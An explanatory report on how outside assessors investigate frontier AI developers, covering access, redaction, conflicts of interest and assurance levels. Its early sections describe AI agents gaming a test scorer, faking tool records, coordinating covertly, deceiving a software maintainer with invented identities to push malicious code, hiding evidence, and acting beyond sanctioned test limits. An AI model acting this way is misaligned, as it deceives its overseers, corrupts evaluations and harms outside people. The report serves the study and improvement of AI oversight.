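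The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading full-time would need about 30 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

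From this material they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main motive appeared to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could still get a passing score.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge how much they had to trust their AI helpers, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. The investigators saw no case in which the analysing model lied, but doubt that they would have noticed. They expect other errors remain.

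The return visits improved the evidence a good deal. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit the team received 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. Until then the investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage of a project. It was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work. A report written after the planned two days would have contained that mistake.

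By the end, the team thought it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had faked. The fakes the team found were all small, obvious trials, but a skilful forgery would be much harder to find.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's response and planned repairs, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They say that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

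The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did and how they reasoned, but little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants fuller investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the planned remedies address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

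### UK AISI's tests on the live internet

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, UK AISI, an assessor, had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents running on seven models had to solve a simulated hacking challenge. The institute gave the agents real internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

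In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute considered this its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

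The live connection made this behaviour visible, because a sealed simulation contains no real people to deceive. The institute had already been using live access in its cyber tests for some time, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. As models improved, the same test conditions became more dangerous, and the institute admits that it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough.

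Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These numbers shouldn't be read as failure rates for the two models. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left behind. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

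Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because the institute did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. In its later simulations with GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence about scope prevented most of the attacks, which suggests that the omission mattered.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. Once alerted, staff contained the incident in about an hour. The institute has since begun searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have overlooked, and it plans to have METR review the incident. An assessor's earlier report can therefore be incomplete even about its own tests.

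### Warnings that came true and findings that changed a release

Some outside work did anticipate these events. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. The attack on Hugging Face was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI's staff had started the agents. Still, hundreds of agents pursued their own project for days without OpenAI's knowledge, and Hugging Face was able to cut off their access. METR had also found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, a result that Wijk and colleagues cite. OpenAI later identified persistence on apparently impossible tasks as one of the main causes of the attack.

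METR had no access to the research model, which OpenAI began training only in May or June. Yet METR's company-wide review described the danger better than a test of any one product could have.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol has a mixed record. Besides the frequent cheating, METR mentioned internal incidents that OpenAI had shared, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results. Both documents had identified the right tendency, since within three weeks agents running on Sol had joined the attack, and some had copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

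METR was less successful when it took the visible misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also catch anything worse. In July, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it began, and after Hugging Face had announced it. However, METR had been thinking of catastrophic dangers such as systematic power-seeking, while the July agents were trying to cheat on a test. METR's reassurance has held up less well than its warning that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

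Outside findings have also changed products before launch. UK AISI's repeated attacks on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025 led OpenAI to alter its safeguards against biological misuse, and METR's recommendations changed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. These are probably the clearest recorded cases of an outsider finding a weakness and the developer acting on it before launch. It is much harder to show that the changes prevented any harm. Very few people try to make a biological weapon with a chatbot, so one would expect a year without such an attack whether or not the fixes worked.

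Forecasts are easier to check against later results when the behaviour is common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most pre-release tests give limited evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too little, are unrepresentative and look like tests. In the paper's method, the new model continues anonymised conversations with an earlier model, as in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks with Astra. The researchers use the new model's replies to estimate how often unwanted behaviour will occur after release. According to The Decoder, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

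That is a promising result, although its value depends on how well a simple guess, such as "errors will keep falling", would have done on the same cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests. The method might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, but only if someone had thought to count flattering replies. It could not have predicted the July attack, because ordinary conversations contain nothing like an impossible hacking task with the safeguards off.

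### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Counting cases would not reliably show how often assessors are right, because too much of the record is ambiguous or missing. Each combination of report and outcome has at least two explanations.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor raised the problem | The developer ignored the warning, or its fix failed | The fix worked, or the warning was mistaken |
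| The assessor did not raise it | The assessor missed it, or had not looked for it | The model was sound, or the fault has not appeared yet |

A catch rate calculated only from publicly known faults can be far off. Suppose assessors test 100 models, 20 of which have a serious fault. They find 12 of the faults, a catch rate of 60%, and the developers fix all 12 before release. Of the eight faulty models that are released, four cause a public incident within a year. Someone who counts only incidents will see four faults, all of them missed, and conclude that the assessors catch nothing. If the developers also announce the 12 fixes, the same person will calculate 12 out of 16, or 75%, which is too high because the other four faults have not yet caused a public incident.

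OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same difficulty with a real model. Since OpenAI did not release it, the public will never learn whether it would have harmed anyone, and so cannot tell whether shelving it prevented a disaster or was an unnecessary delay.

Harm can also stay hidden for months. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but the public heard of them only at the end of July, after OpenAI's had become news. Any count made in June would have missed them. The known cases are also a biased sample, because people investigate a test far more closely after an accident than after a smooth launch.

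Even when outsiders write a report, the public rarely sees all of it. METR and Redwood's private report on the Hugging Face attack contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Without the full text, readers often can't tell whether the assessors raised a problem that later caused harm.

Many published statements are also too vague to check against what happened later. For example, the statement that outside experts tested a model before release can be true no matter what the model does afterwards.

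## Setting the terms of an outside assessment: independence, access and publication

An assessor and a developer agree on terms before testing begins, and those terms largely determine how precise the assessor can be in public. They cover who does the work, who pays, which questions the assessor may pursue, what it may see and what it may publish. Six companies committed to independent evaluation in the White House accord of September 2026, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the accord did not specify how assessors should carry it out. Each developer has therefore negotiated its own terms.

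### The four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations' first assessments concern models in training and in use inside OpenAI. The table combines details from thezvi, ITPro, Mother Jones (whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright) and Transluce's announcement.

| Assessor | Question | Team | Length | Access | Publication |
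|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Six people | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports, with limited redactions |
| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Size unclear | Unclear | Checkpoints, records of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Public reporting expected, detailed terms unclear |
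| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Size unclear | Six weeks on site | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Public reporting expected, detailed terms unclear |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training, and how can OpenAI correct faults? | Interpretability researchers, number unclear | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings public, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

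*Reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine the company's monitoring.

### Who chooses the assessor

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own assessors, and experts told Reuters that this threatens independence. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones.

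There are reasons to let a developer choose its assessor. Few groups have the skills, developers grant access voluntarily, and a company will probably show more to people it trusts. It also has good reason to check the background of anyone who will work near its model weights. But a developer can pass over a group that embarrassed it last time, and in a field of a few hundred people, other assessors will notice. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

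Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily work, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. An independent body could assign AI assessors in the same way, from a list of qualified groups. Until such a body exists, a developer can at least agree to reject individuals only for a stated security risk or conflict of interest, and let the assessor publish how many people the developer rejected.

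### Who pays, and other conflicts of interest

METR takes no payment for assessing risk. It acknowledges in its *Featured Research* that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. The free model use METR accepted for the Hugging Face investigation was worth roughly $400,000, about 0.6% of that sum, so OpenAI has little financial influence over METR.

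Control over access gives OpenAI more influence over METR than money would, because no donor can supply an unreleased model. METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but anyone could download those models. METR also advises developers on their safety policies, so it may later have to judge a company by a policy it helped shape.

Commercial assessors charge developers for their work, as financial auditors charge the companies they audit. Fees let assessors hire staff without waiting for donors, and they make developers pay for checking their own products. The danger lies mostly in repeat business, which can discourage harsh reports even if the developer makes no threats. Suppose a firm charges $500,000 for an assessment and expects three more contracts from that client at the same price. If a harsh report makes losing those contracts 20 percentage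 points more likely, it costs the firm $300,000 in expected income, more than half the fee for the job.

An assessor's employees have a larger stake if they own shares in a developer, because they lose money if a report delays a launch. Reuters notes that the leading companies may soon sell shares to the public. A possible takeover has a similar effect. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining counts in Goodfire's favour, but the price shows how much a client's goodwill could be worth to an assessor. thezvi also thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

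Staff also move between assessors and developers. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. AI assessors could adopt a similar waiting period, although it would make hiring harder in such a small field.

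Pooled funding would weaken the link between payment and results. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and an independent board would use it to hire and assign assessors. Fees from listed companies already fund the American board that oversees company auditors. Evidence for pooled funding also comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less.

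The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much pooled payment achieved alone. Pollution readings are also much easier for a second person to recheck than judgements about what a model is inclined to do. Still, the experiment is a strong reason to combine pooled payment with random assignment and spot checks.

Public funding is the other main option, and UK AISI is already funded this way. A government institute doesn't rely on fees from the developers it assesses, but its budget depends on politicians, who may want good relations with the industry. Public funding doesn't guarantee access either, since UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

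### Who sets the questions

In 2025 OpenAI described its outside laboratory work as open-ended testing, in which teams apply their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. The November agreements go deeper into the company but fix the subject more tightly. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no reason to undermine its control over them.
2. Models do not try to undermine that control even when skilled testers push them to.
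3. No model has tried to do so while working inside the company.
4. If a model planned such subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are good claims to audit because evidence could show each one is wrong. They also depend on one another. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, finding no attempts in the internal records supports the third claim much less. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Readers of the second report should start with detectability.

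METR will have more freedom to set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns, but within a narrower area, limited to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That run is a sensible place to start, although an assessment limited to it would miss a dangerous tendency that appeared only in a smaller experiment. OpenAI concedes in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October.

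According to Reuters, OpenAI thinks developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. This lets the developer prepare the data and limit what it exposes, and it stops the assessor from straying into unrelated questions. But assessors can't list problems they don't yet know about. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had no mandate to judge how well OpenAI responded, which turned out to be one of the main questions. A fixed scope does much less harm if the assessor can ask to extend it and can publish the request when the developer refuses.

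### What the assessor may see and whom it may interview

Assessors have asked for access to more than model outputs. In October METR proposed that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved in an incident, try to reproduce the behaviour and interview staff. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". IP protection is the broadest of these grounds, because the details of how a company trains a model are valuable to its rivals and central to judging the model's risks.

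Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the November programme far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo talks mainly with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

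OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to other employees and can seek formal statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

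The lack of a standard reasonably explains starting with a pilot, but not why the terms are narrower than what Altman promised two months earlier. OpenAI also had proposals to work from. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed an open letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR's October proposal included private interviews with staff.

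Full access to internal chat would be harder to justify, since it contains personal matters, legal advice and commercial plans. A developer could instead give outside assessors access to the channels where staff handle incidents and discuss test results. An assessor with access to them might have connected the agents' message board, which one OpenAI team noticed in May 2026, with the security incident that others handled in July.

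Rules about interviews can greatly affect what an assessor learns. Suppose five employees know about a fault, and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it in a private conversation. An assessor who talks to all five has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If the assessor may interview only two of them, the chance falls to 51%. If all five are available but fear of punishment cuts each person's chance of speaking to 5%, it falls to 23%. The numbers are invented, but fear of punishment can clearly keep more from an assessor than a restricted interview list does.

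### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly challenged their dismissal by OpenAI the week before. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

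Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", though she did not give her contact with assessors as the reason for her dismissal.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a note of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond the matters in the researchers' open letter, and denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings. The note gives no details of the violations, so outsiders have no good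 way to decide between the accounts.

Both sides could also be sincere. If an employee's job is to explain an incident to METR, and nobody has written down which facts he may share, he can believe he is doing his job while his managers believe he is leaking. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and signed its new agreement with METR less than six weeks later.

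The researchers also warned in their letter of a chilling effect on former colleagues. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an assessor are safe. An assessor who then hears nothing from staff can't tell whether they had nothing to report or were afraid to speak.

Protected contact can prevent this. The developer gives its staff a written list of what they may share with the assessor, promises not to punish truthful answers within that list, and allows private interviews. If it suspects a leak, someone outside the employee's chain of command investigates. The developer can still dismiss someone who gives secrets to a rival, but it would have to cite a rule the person could have read beforehand.

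### Protecting secrets and containing tests

Developers worry that embedded staff will carry what they learn to competitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two reviewers from METR and Redwood Research who tested OpenAI's internal monitoring worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Reuters reports that developers and assessors have also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

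Requiring assessors to use company devices is a simple precaution that does little harm to independence. An observer does much more harm if he also sits in on interviews, because employees then know that management will learn what they said. A bar on working for two companies is reasonable for an individual who knows one company's training methods in detail. Applied to a whole organisation, it would prevent useful comparisons between developers, such as METR's comparison of four in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

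Assessors also have to protect the material developers share with them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The incidents were minor, but they give developers a reason to keep their most valuable files on their own machines.

The agreement also needs to cover damage to outsiders. In August OpenAI (2026) reported that two external testing partners had found cases where models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Before such a test, the developer and assessor must agree on who monitors it, who can stop it at any hour and who warns anyone affected.

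### Redaction, attestation and the right to publish

In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reported assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". This practice lets the developer decide which findings readers see. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

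The terms under negotiation were less generous at first. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred a firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the assessor learns inside the company, such a clause in effect gives the developer a veto over publication.

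A developer needs some power to redact the report. Publishing a working jailbreak or an unrepaired security hole would help attackers, and customers have a right to privacy. The important questions are which grounds for redaction are allowed and whether readers can see that something is missing.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles redaction fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from assessing those conclusions. For instance, if OpenAI has the number of monitor failures removed, Apollo could still report that it judged the failures serious and that readers can't check this judgement. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess, so that readers don't assume it examined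 them and found no problems.

The rule on interviews is more unusual. Apollo can publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests that it is correct or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs and publish what it finds. If it has no access to the logs, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can't publish the claim, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and that this weakens Apollo's conclusions about monitoring.

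The rule protects OpenAI and readers from rumours and mistakes, since an engineer may misremember the week. But it gives the company the most control over evidence that only its staff can provide. A request for attestation may also reveal who talked if only three people knew that the monitor was off. Apollo could reduce that risk by asking for relevant records first, or by sending its requests in batches that mix information from many conversations.

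Developers can influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. Such comments can correct errors, but a change of emphasis can also make a serious finding less prominent. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ, which lets readers judge whether the changes weakened the review.

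The terms should also limit how long a developer can spend on redactions, because without a limit it can hold a report back until after a launch. METR asked for timely publication in its October proposal. A contract could give the developer 30 days to request redactions, after which the assessor may publish, with an exception for unfixed security holes.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic put its own pledge into practice a month before OpenAI did. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR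 as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, in contrast to Apollo's list of approved staff at OpenAI.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them in public without revealing what they cover. Other assessors get less:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
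| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, but with redactions that the assessor can challenge publicly | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That is understandable for a trial period, but it doesn't match "without editorial control", and readers should treat a report written on these terms as one Anthropic has approved. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an Accenture business, as its first embedded evaluator. The terms were still unsettled when Anthropic announced that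 partnership.

So far Anthropic has come close to meeting its pledge with one assessor. METR's heavily redacted review of the company's research pace was published on 5 November. NPR reported that it prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation, which suggests that the freedom to publish is real. However, METR had begun the review before Anthropic announced the October terms.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects such a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and to leave some areas unreviewed. His objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's assessors, who have narrower access, though their questions are also narrower. In both cases,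 a list of what the team examined and what it had no time to examine would show how serious the problem is.

### When to retest and how to settle disputes

An assessment becomes outdated when the system changes, so the parties need to agree beforehand which changes require a new one. METR's work on the February risk report is a model for this. METR reviewed changes Anthropic planned to make to the report and promised a further update if the published version contained anything else that materially affected its opinion.

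Reasonable triggers for retesting a model are a new checkpoint, weaker safeguards, more powerful tools, access for a new group of customers, and a serious incident. A reported fix for a severe finding should also trigger a retest. The developer has to reserve money and staff time for retests at the start. A few days set aside for this might have let METR and Redwood Research check OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring system before they published.

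Minor disagreements over wording are best settled privately, which is quick and protects secrets. If private talks fail, an assessor with rights like METR's at Anthropic can make the dispute public. This puts some pressure on the developer, but readers who can't see the redacted text can't tell who is right. An independent referee with clearance to read that text could decide whether a redaction fits the agreed grounds. The remaining option is for the assessor to withdraw, which protects the public only if the assessor is allowed to announce that it has withdrawn and why. Otherwise, outsiders may assume it finished the assessment.

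### Minimum terms

| Term | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The developer may reject an assessor's staff only for a stated security risk or conflict of interest | The developer excludes its critics |
| The fee is fixed in advance, independent of the result, and public | The assessor softens its findings to earn more |
| The assessor discloses other income from the developer, shares, takeover talks and recent or planned job moves | Readers trust a judgement without knowing who gains from it |
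| The assessor may ask to widen the scope and may publish refusals | A serious problem stays hidden because it lies just outside the agreed question |
| The agreement lists the versions, records and systems that the assessor will see, with a start date | The access arrives too late or covers the wrong version |
| The assessor may interview relevant staff privately, including people the developer did not suggest | The assessor hears only from people whom management chose |
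| Staff have written rules on what they may share and protection from retaliation | Employees stay silent, and the assessor mistakes silence for safety |
| Sensitive files stay on the developer's machines, and no observer attends interviews | Secrets leak, or security measures become a way to watch witnesses |
| A named person monitors each risky test and can stop it at any time | The assessment itself harms outsiders |
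| The developer may redact only on listed grounds, and the assessor may explain the effect on its conclusions | The developer removes bad news as a trade secret |
| The assessor may publish without approval once a fixed period for redactions ends | The developer blocks the report or delays it until after launch |
| The assessor states what it could not assess and which statements the developer declined to confirm | Readers take a gap in the evidence for a clean result |
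| Named changes, incidents and severe fixes trigger a retest, with time and money set aside | An old result continues to support a system that has changed |
| A referee settles disputes over redactions, and the assessor may announce its withdrawal | The developer wins every dispute by waiting |

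## Assurance levels, accreditation and legal duties to be audited

Two reports can both be called an "independent assessment" even if one assessor tested a model through an API for ten days and the other spent four months inside the company. Financial auditors state the level of assurance behind their conclusions. An annual audit gives "reasonable" assurance, while a lighter review gives only "limited" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

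| Level | Length | Access | Main methods | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with filters the auditor can switch off, and some internal documents | Private capability tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Nearly everything the company states | Possible now, with early pilots complete |
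| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to several systems, samples of training logs, records of computing power, full safety cases, past incidents | Rerunning some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checks for sandbagging, interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, and the right to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as managers make them | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
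| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams, including access to hardware | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, destructive tests on sample chips, rewards for whistleblowers | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

A high level doesn't imply good news. An auditor with deep access could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

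Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few leading ones. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They took the idea for AAL-4 partly from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat, and they think governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

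### Which errors each level can rule out

At AAL-1 an auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor can't rule out abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, or a gap between the documents and what staff do. The auditor also learns little about the company's other models, so most of the four errors of generalisation remain possible. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call such work an audit.

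At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It can rerun a sample of the company's tests and find that the company reported only the favourable ones, or learn from interviews that nobody follows the release checklist. The auditor also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use, which guards against some changes of settings after the test. It can still miss problems in systems outside the sample.

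An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything and checks how the company has used its computing power. A large secret training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. To fool this auditor, a company would have to tamper with the monitoring or get several parties to collude. AAL-4 adds checks on the monitoring and the hardware, so the conclusion holds even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat.

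Audits at the two lower levels are much better at finding mistakes than fraud, because someone who wants to hide a problem can choose where to hide it. Suppose a company has records of 40 release decisions and an AAL-2 auditor picks eight at random. If staff carelessly skipped a required check in 20 of the 40 cases, the auditor has a 99.8% chance of picking at least one of them. If managers falsified only two records, the chance of picking either is 36%, and the auditor must then recognise the forgery. If managers left a model out of the records altogether, the auditor cannot pick it. An AAL-1 auditor might see only the company's summary of its records.

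### Placing a published assessment on the scale

METR and Redwood Research's 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring has features that fit different assurance levels. The two reviewers read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff, which is roughly the depth of access expected at AAL-2.

In other respects the review looks like AAL-1. It took weeks rather than months. It covered one system, so it provides no evidence about matters such as the protection of model weights. The reviewers did not evaluate OpenAI's later changes or verify its fixes, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would check that the system it examined was still the one in use.

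AAL-1 is therefore the fairer grade for the review as a whole. Judging it only by the reviewers' access would overrate it. The low grade does little to weaken the evidence for the vulnerabilities the reviewers found, which they could confirm in the code, but it is a much stronger reason for caution about the parts of the system where they found nothing.

METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic's research pace, which drew on internal data and staff interviews, comes closer to AAL-2. But it covered only one narrow question, so it can't support an AAL-2 conclusion about the company's overall safety.

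### When a conclusion expires

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered a period only a few months before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI did not yet have the research model behind most of that attack. If METR had set its conclusions about OpenAI to expire when the company began using a substantially stronger model internally, and OpenAI had announced the change, readers would have known by July that they had no current outside evidence.

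Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its *validity conditions*: the model version, the safety settings, how people access the model, and which changes would require a new review. For example, a conclusion might cover only one checkpoint, with named filters, in the public app, and lapse after six months or sooner if one of those changes occurs. The fixed date is useful because a developer may not notice or report such a change.

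Different parts of a company change at different speeds, and reviewing all of them at the same interval would waste effort on some and miss changes in others. Brundage and colleagues suggest three rhythms:

- A deep review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as management, safety culture, physical and digital security, and the procedure for approving a release.
- A review after each important event, such as a large training run, a release or a serious incident.
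- Continuous automated monitoring for things that can change overnight, such as filters, system prompts and the model's behaviour through the API.

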